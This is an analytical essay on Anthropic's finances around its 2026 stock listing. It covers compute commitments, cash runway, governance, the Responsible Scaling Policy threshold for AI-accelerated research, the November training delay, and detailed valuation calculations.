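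The second and third premises have good support. From late 2027 the payments average about $117 billion a year, well above current sales, and most revenue comes from recent models. Slowing down could also delay the further money Amazon and Google have promised, since some of it depends on capacity milestones or revenue.

The first premise was only partly true in late 2026. Anthropic could have trained less and let some of its short-term capacity lapse, saving up to $5 billion a quarter. But it plans to replace this capacity with long-term contracts, and the largest of these, apart from the SpaceX deal, are hard to leave. As these contracts start, Anthropic will save less money by cutting back on training.

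#### Existing models can use the capacity

Anthropic could use the computers it had set aside for training to serve customers instead. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. At that rate, shifting a tenth of the $6.5 billion that went to training and other uses to serving customers could have brought in more than $4 billion, if there had been enough demand.

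Some would have, since many companies using Claude complained of usage limits. But demand is limited too, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter even though it bought much more computing. Customers also lose interest in a model once a competitor offers a better one, so this reply is convincing for a delay of some months but much less so for one of several years.

The effects of a delay also depend on whether the model has already been trained. Postponing training frees computers immediately and reduces sales only later, when the model would have gone on sale. Holding back a finished model reduces sales immediately but frees hardly any computers.

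#### Cash buys time

Anthropic raised $141 billion before the IPO, by Mowshowitz's count, and has spent little of it. It had about $239 billion after the listing.

The table estimates how long this would last if sales stopped growing or fell at the start of October 2026. Its other assumptions match those in the earlier calculation where Anthropic keeps every computing contract.

| Annual sales | Cash used in the first year | Cash used in each later year | Cash runs out |
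|---|---|---|---|
| $67.8 billion, as in the third quarter | $21 billion | $68 billion | December 2030 |
| A quarter lower | $38 billion | $85 billion | early 2030 |
| Half as much | $55 billion | $102 billion | mid-2029 |

If Anthropic suddenly lost half its sales, it could still pay its bills for almost three years. Its managers would react long before the money ran out, but a delay of a few months would not threaten the company.

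But the cost of waiting rises steeply. A year without growth would use about $21 billion of cash if it ended in September 2027, and more than three times as much in any of the three years after that. Slowing down would therefore cost Anthropic least before the large payments begin. If its models become more dangerous as they improve, Anthropic will most need to slow down when doing so costs the most.

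#### The mission can come before profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law lets its directors accept lower profits to serve its public purpose. The law doesn't require them to, and courts largely defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision.

Ordinary shareholders could not force Anthropic to speed up either. Anthropic says on the cover of the public filing that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders therefore hold much of the power to slow down.

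This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders, and public benefit status makes it easier for the company to give up profit. But its suppliers Google and Amazon can still demand their minimum payments, whatever Anthropic's legal form or motives.

Anthropic has given up business on principle before. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting a related Pentagon designation in court when it filed to go public. But that dispute was about how customers use Claude, and refusing certain uses doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind its competitors.

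The mission does not always favour going slowly, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the strategy encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's directors could sincerely decide that the company's public purpose requires it to keep up with its competitors.

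The fourth premise would not hold in an industry-wide slowdown, because customers could not leave for a rival that kept going. But the computing contracts would remain in place. Sales could still grow as more businesses adopted existing models, but every company with large computing commitments would have a reason to lobby for weaker limits.

### The November threshold

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website as a "voluntary framework" for handling catastrophic risks. The policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research.

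Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect progress at twice the normal pace, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on other factors, such as the supply of computers.

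| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic published it | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Amended filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably did not meet it |
| 10 November | Amended filing | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build |

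The last two positions are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other includes a forecast.

Outsiders disagreed about the date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of the August report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards a later date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without seeing the unredacted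 report.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check its decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic also has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

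#### What the threshold required

Under the policy, Anthropic intends at this stage to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments, better tests of its safeguards, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these plans requires Anthropic to delay a model, and in the filing of 10 November the company promised only further reports while it was "evaluating the implications".

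The announcement had no visible effect on releases at first. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same week. The filing in which it said it had met the threshold also listed $5.5 billion more in computing commitments than the filing eight days earlier.

#### What changed on 30 November

Anthropic made larger changes when Amodei published his second essay, eleven days after the shares began trading. It postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it also delayed the full internal use of another frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was pausing general releases of new advanced models. Parekh says the pause will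 last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. Safety researchers can use the model during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the company's offer hopelessly small and assumes for the sake of argument that the most dangerous level of AI is six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days before that point, and Amodei's proposed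 legal waits would add 360 to 540 days.

It is unclear whether the threshold led to any of this. Amodei said the training delay was a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety and did not follow any incident. The pause in releases is about misuse, a separate problem from AI that accelerates research. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

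The changes nevertheless show that Anthropic was willing to do more alone than it had promised in September. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The financial sacrifice was probably modest. Customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If the next model raised annualized sales by $10 billion, about the increase in October after Opus 5.5 came out, selling it six weeks later would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, or 0.5% of the company's cash after the listing. The pause in releases could cost more if it lasts. No coverage of the announcement reports a cut in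 computing contracts.

The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, suggested that the short waiting period showed the pressure from investors to keep releasing models. But the company's shares closed up 15.9% that day, at $106.45. Investors may have been reacting to something else. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

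Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Only an extension into late 2027 would overlap with the much larger computing payments and force the company to choose between a slower pace and a bill it could not cover from sales.

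## The valuation, from target to trading

In August 2026 several of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected it to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion or more. They already owned shares, so they stood to benefit from a high valuation. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) compares the figure with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May and SpaceX's $1.77 trillion listing in June, which was then the record. *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, avoided the question of valuation in investor briefings. It traces a valuation near $2 trillion to internal projections of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. At that valuation, investors would be paying about ten times the revenue Anthropic projected for two years later.

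Expectations fell in October. *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* (Weinberg) reported that some investors left a meeting with the company thinking it would have to moderate its valuation target. By mid-November Anthropic was proposing $70 to $78 a share, a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion according to Blakeley (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us*.

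### The price as a multiple of revenue

Investors often divide a company's value by its revenue, especially when it has no profit. For Anthropic, the result depends heavily on which revenue figure they use.

| Revenue | Amount | Multiple at $965 billion | Multiple at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 210 | 435 |
| Recognised in the 12 months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 27 | 57 |
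| Run rate in May 2026 | $47 billion | 21 | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 14 | 29.5 |

The multiple of 435 is calculated correctly but misleading, because by late 2026 Anthropic was selling more every month than it had in the whole of 2025. The May run rate is also out of date, though less so. For a company growing this fast, the price and the sales should come from about the same date. The fairest multiple for a November listing is therefore the last one, about 30, which also uses revenue from the accounts rather than a run rate.

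Comparing each valuation with the run rate at the time also shows how ambitious the target was. In May investors paid 21 times the run rate. By the end of July the run rate was $65 billion, so the $2 trillion target was 31 times the run rate. Sales growth accounted for less than half of the proposed increase in value, and the rest required investors to pay about 50% more for each dollar of sales.

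Thirty times revenue is high even for a successful technology company, and Anthropic's multiple would be roughly 35 if it deducted the fees that cloud marketplaces keep from its revenue. Alphabet and Apple were each worth about 11 times revenue, and Nvidia about 23 times, based on the August valuations and annual results that Gerut gives. But none of those three was growing nearly as fast as Anthropic, and a buyer who expects sales to double soon can reasonably pay a higher multiple of current sales.

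### Working backwards from $2 trillion

Gerut estimated the profit Anthropic would need if investors valued it like an ordinary large technology company. The average company in the Nasdaq-100 index traded at about 34 times its past year's profit and 25 times its expected profit for the next year. At those multiples, a $2 trillion valuation would require $59 billion to $79 billion of profit a year. For comparison, Amazon earned a profit of $77.7 billion in its last financial year.

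Anthropic could not have earned that much in 2026 at any plausible profit margin, since $59 billion is 87% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Alphabet's profit margin was about 33%. At that margin, Anthropic would need $180 billion to $240 billion of revenue, a range that includes its reported projection for 2028.

Even if Anthropic met the projection, a buyer at $2 trillion would have waited two years just for that price to become normal relative to profit. An investor who wants 12% a year would need the company to be worth $2.5 trillion by then, which would raise the required profit to between $74 billion and $100 billion.

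PitchBook used a different method in June, asking what Anthropic must achieve by 2030 to justify $965 billion. It assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that the company's cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. It concluded that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, meaning the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. The calculation goes roughly like this for $130 billion:

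- Cash flow in 2031: $130 billion × 1.03 = $133.9 billion
- Value of the company at the end of 2030: $133.9 billion ÷ (12% − 3%) = $1,488 billion
- Value four years earlier: $1,488 billion ÷ 1.12⁴ = about $946 billion

Cash generated before 2030 could supply the small remainder. PitchBook expected Anthropic to turn 30% to 35% of revenue into free cash flow if its gross margin was 40% to 50%. At that rate, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030.

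The table scales both estimates in proportion to the price and keeps PitchBook's margins, rate of return and long-run growth. Adjusting for the few months between PitchBook's June estimate and the listing would lower the 2030 figures by about 5%.

| | To justify $965 billion | To justify $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit, at Nasdaq-100 multiples | $28–39 billion | $59–79 billion |
| Free cash flow in 2030, PitchBook's method | $120–135 billion | $249–280 billion |
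| Revenue in 2030, PitchBook's method | $345–450 billion | $715–933 billion |

Anthropic would need revenue in 2030 of about twice Alphabet's latest annual total to justify a $2 trillion valuation. To reach that level, sales would have to grow 80% to 93% a year for four years from the third-quarter rate. PitchBook's optimistic case, which assumed higher margins, supported a valuation of at most $1.65 trillion.

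The two methods give such different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about 2030. PitchBook's formula values the company at about 11 times that year's cash flow, as if its fast growth were over. If investors were still willing to pay 25 times profit, a 2030 profit of $126 billion would be enough to give someone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation a return of 12% a year. A buyer therefore has to judge both how large Anthropic will be in 2030 and how much it will grow after that.

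Fried cites a simpler estimate from the investment firm Theory Ventures, that a $2 trillion valuation "would require 50% growth". If this means 50% a year, sales would reach about $343 billion after four years, slightly less than the minimum PitchBook considered necessary for a $965 billion valuation.

#### The gross margin test

PitchBook didn't have Anthropic's cost of revenue in June, so its margin test subtracted all computing costs, including training. On that basis, Anthropic's margin was about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, just inside the range PitchBook required. Anthropic's 85% gross margin would appear to pass the test easily, but it isn't calculated the same way.

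PitchBook's forecast that Anthropic would recognise $35 billion to $44 billion of revenue in 2026 was too low. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and would reach about $50 billion for the year even if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's.

### The offering

Demand was stronger than Anthropic had planned for. On 17 November it was offering 825 million shares, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. This beat the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20% of the shares were for individual (retail) investors.

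The final total was higher because the banks running the sale used their full option to buy 147 million more shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic put the public offering at $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and the selling shareholders received the rest. Including the $26 billion private sale to suppliers, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees.

The extra shares raised Anthropic's cash after the listing from about $239 billion to $249 billion. If sales stayed flat and it kept every computing contract, it would have about $8 billion left at the end of 2030 instead of falling $2 billion short.

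*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That was a quarter below the backers' target and below SpaceX's value at its listing, although Anthropic raised more money than SpaceX did. The valuation was 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the 21 times the run rate that investors had paid in May. The increase in value since May therefore came almost entirely from higher sales.

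### Two market values for one share price

Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported seven-month lows for US share indexes the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion.

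Both articles used the same share price, so the difference must come from the number of shares. The lower value fits the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the offering. The higher one implies about 18 billion, a "fully diluted" count that adds shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those owed to Amazon and employees.

Reports of Anthropic's valuation continued to conflict for weeks. On 3 December, Eastmoney's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* ("Anthropic shares rise 6.3% to their highest since listing", 2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* ("Anthropic soars by more than 9%", 2026) put it near $2.2 trillion, at a share price only 3% higher.

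The table shows both values. The low is from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Forlini reported that afternoon that the last price was 45% above the offer.

| Date | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
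| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low, the following week | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.41 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| Afternoon of 4 December | about $120 | $1.59 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

The fully diluted value is the right comparison for May's $965 billion, which also included promised shares. The listing added roughly 1.4 billion newly sold shares to May's 16.4 billion, bringing the total close to 18 billion.

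On this count, Anthropic was worth about 8% more on 4 December than the $2 trillion target, which it had also passed briefly with its first trade. Counting only existing shares, it was still about 20% short, but that excludes claims that will almost certainly become shares if the price holds.

The price was then about 32 times annualized third-quarter revenue, or 27 times October's run rate. By PitchBook's method, Anthropic would need roughly $775 billion to $1 trillion of revenue in 2030 to support that price.

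### The bullish and bearish readings

Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, makes the case for the shares. Companies that sell AI tools for law, accounting or programming build them on a handful of leading models, so their growth also increases Anthropic's sales. Terrats runs a company that builds on Claude, so he has direct experience of this but also an interest in Anthropic's success. Many such companies can easily switch to another model, which weakens the argument.

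Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures, quoted by Fried, weighed Anthropic's growth and margin against its computing commitments and the risk of losing customers. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) adds two more risks, that competitors are catching up and that prices are falling.

Some of the bearish evidence is out of date. Terrats concedes that two customers provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, but that figure is for 2025, and the company has since become less dependent on individual customers.

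Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offering price a year later. Fifteen companies from different industries make a small sample, but their record is a reason not to judge the listing on two good weeks. Investors who bought at the first trade were up only about 8% on 4 December, compared with 45% for those who got shares in the offering.

Blakeley objects that Anthropic, its founders and the banks were sure to profit from the listing while others carried the risk. Amodei reportedly planned to sell about $250 million of shares. But The Next Web put his holding at about 2% of the company, so he would have been selling only around 1% of his stake, and his wealth would still have depended overwhelmingly on the later share price.

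### What the share price can show

The auditors' work is much better evidence than a high share price that the figures in the draft are right. Investors took Anthropic's 2025 revenue and losses from its accounts, so an error there would have misled them.

We also can't tell from the share price which figures investors cared about. Between 19 November and 4 December the shares fell by a third from their first trade and then rose by more than 60%, while the 2025 accounts stayed the same. On the morning of 4 December they dropped from $124.17 to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site. Anthropic was also due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which obliges funds that track the index to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the company.

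The price was also set by trading in only a small part of Anthropic. The public offering sold about 8.5% of the company's shares, and earlier investors usually have to wait some months before selling. Once they can sell, the extra supply could lower the price even without bad news about the business.

The price shows that investors were willing to own Anthropic after reading about its losses and computing contracts, so the company can sell more shares to pay its suppliers. At $120 a share, increasing the number of shares by 5% would raise about $79 billion, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the first year. At the November low, the same sale would have raised only $49 billion.

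The share price also determines how Amazon's convertible notes are revalued in Anthropic's next accounts. If the shares were still at about $120 at the end of December, revaluing the notes would add roughly $80 billion to the company's fourth-quarter net loss.
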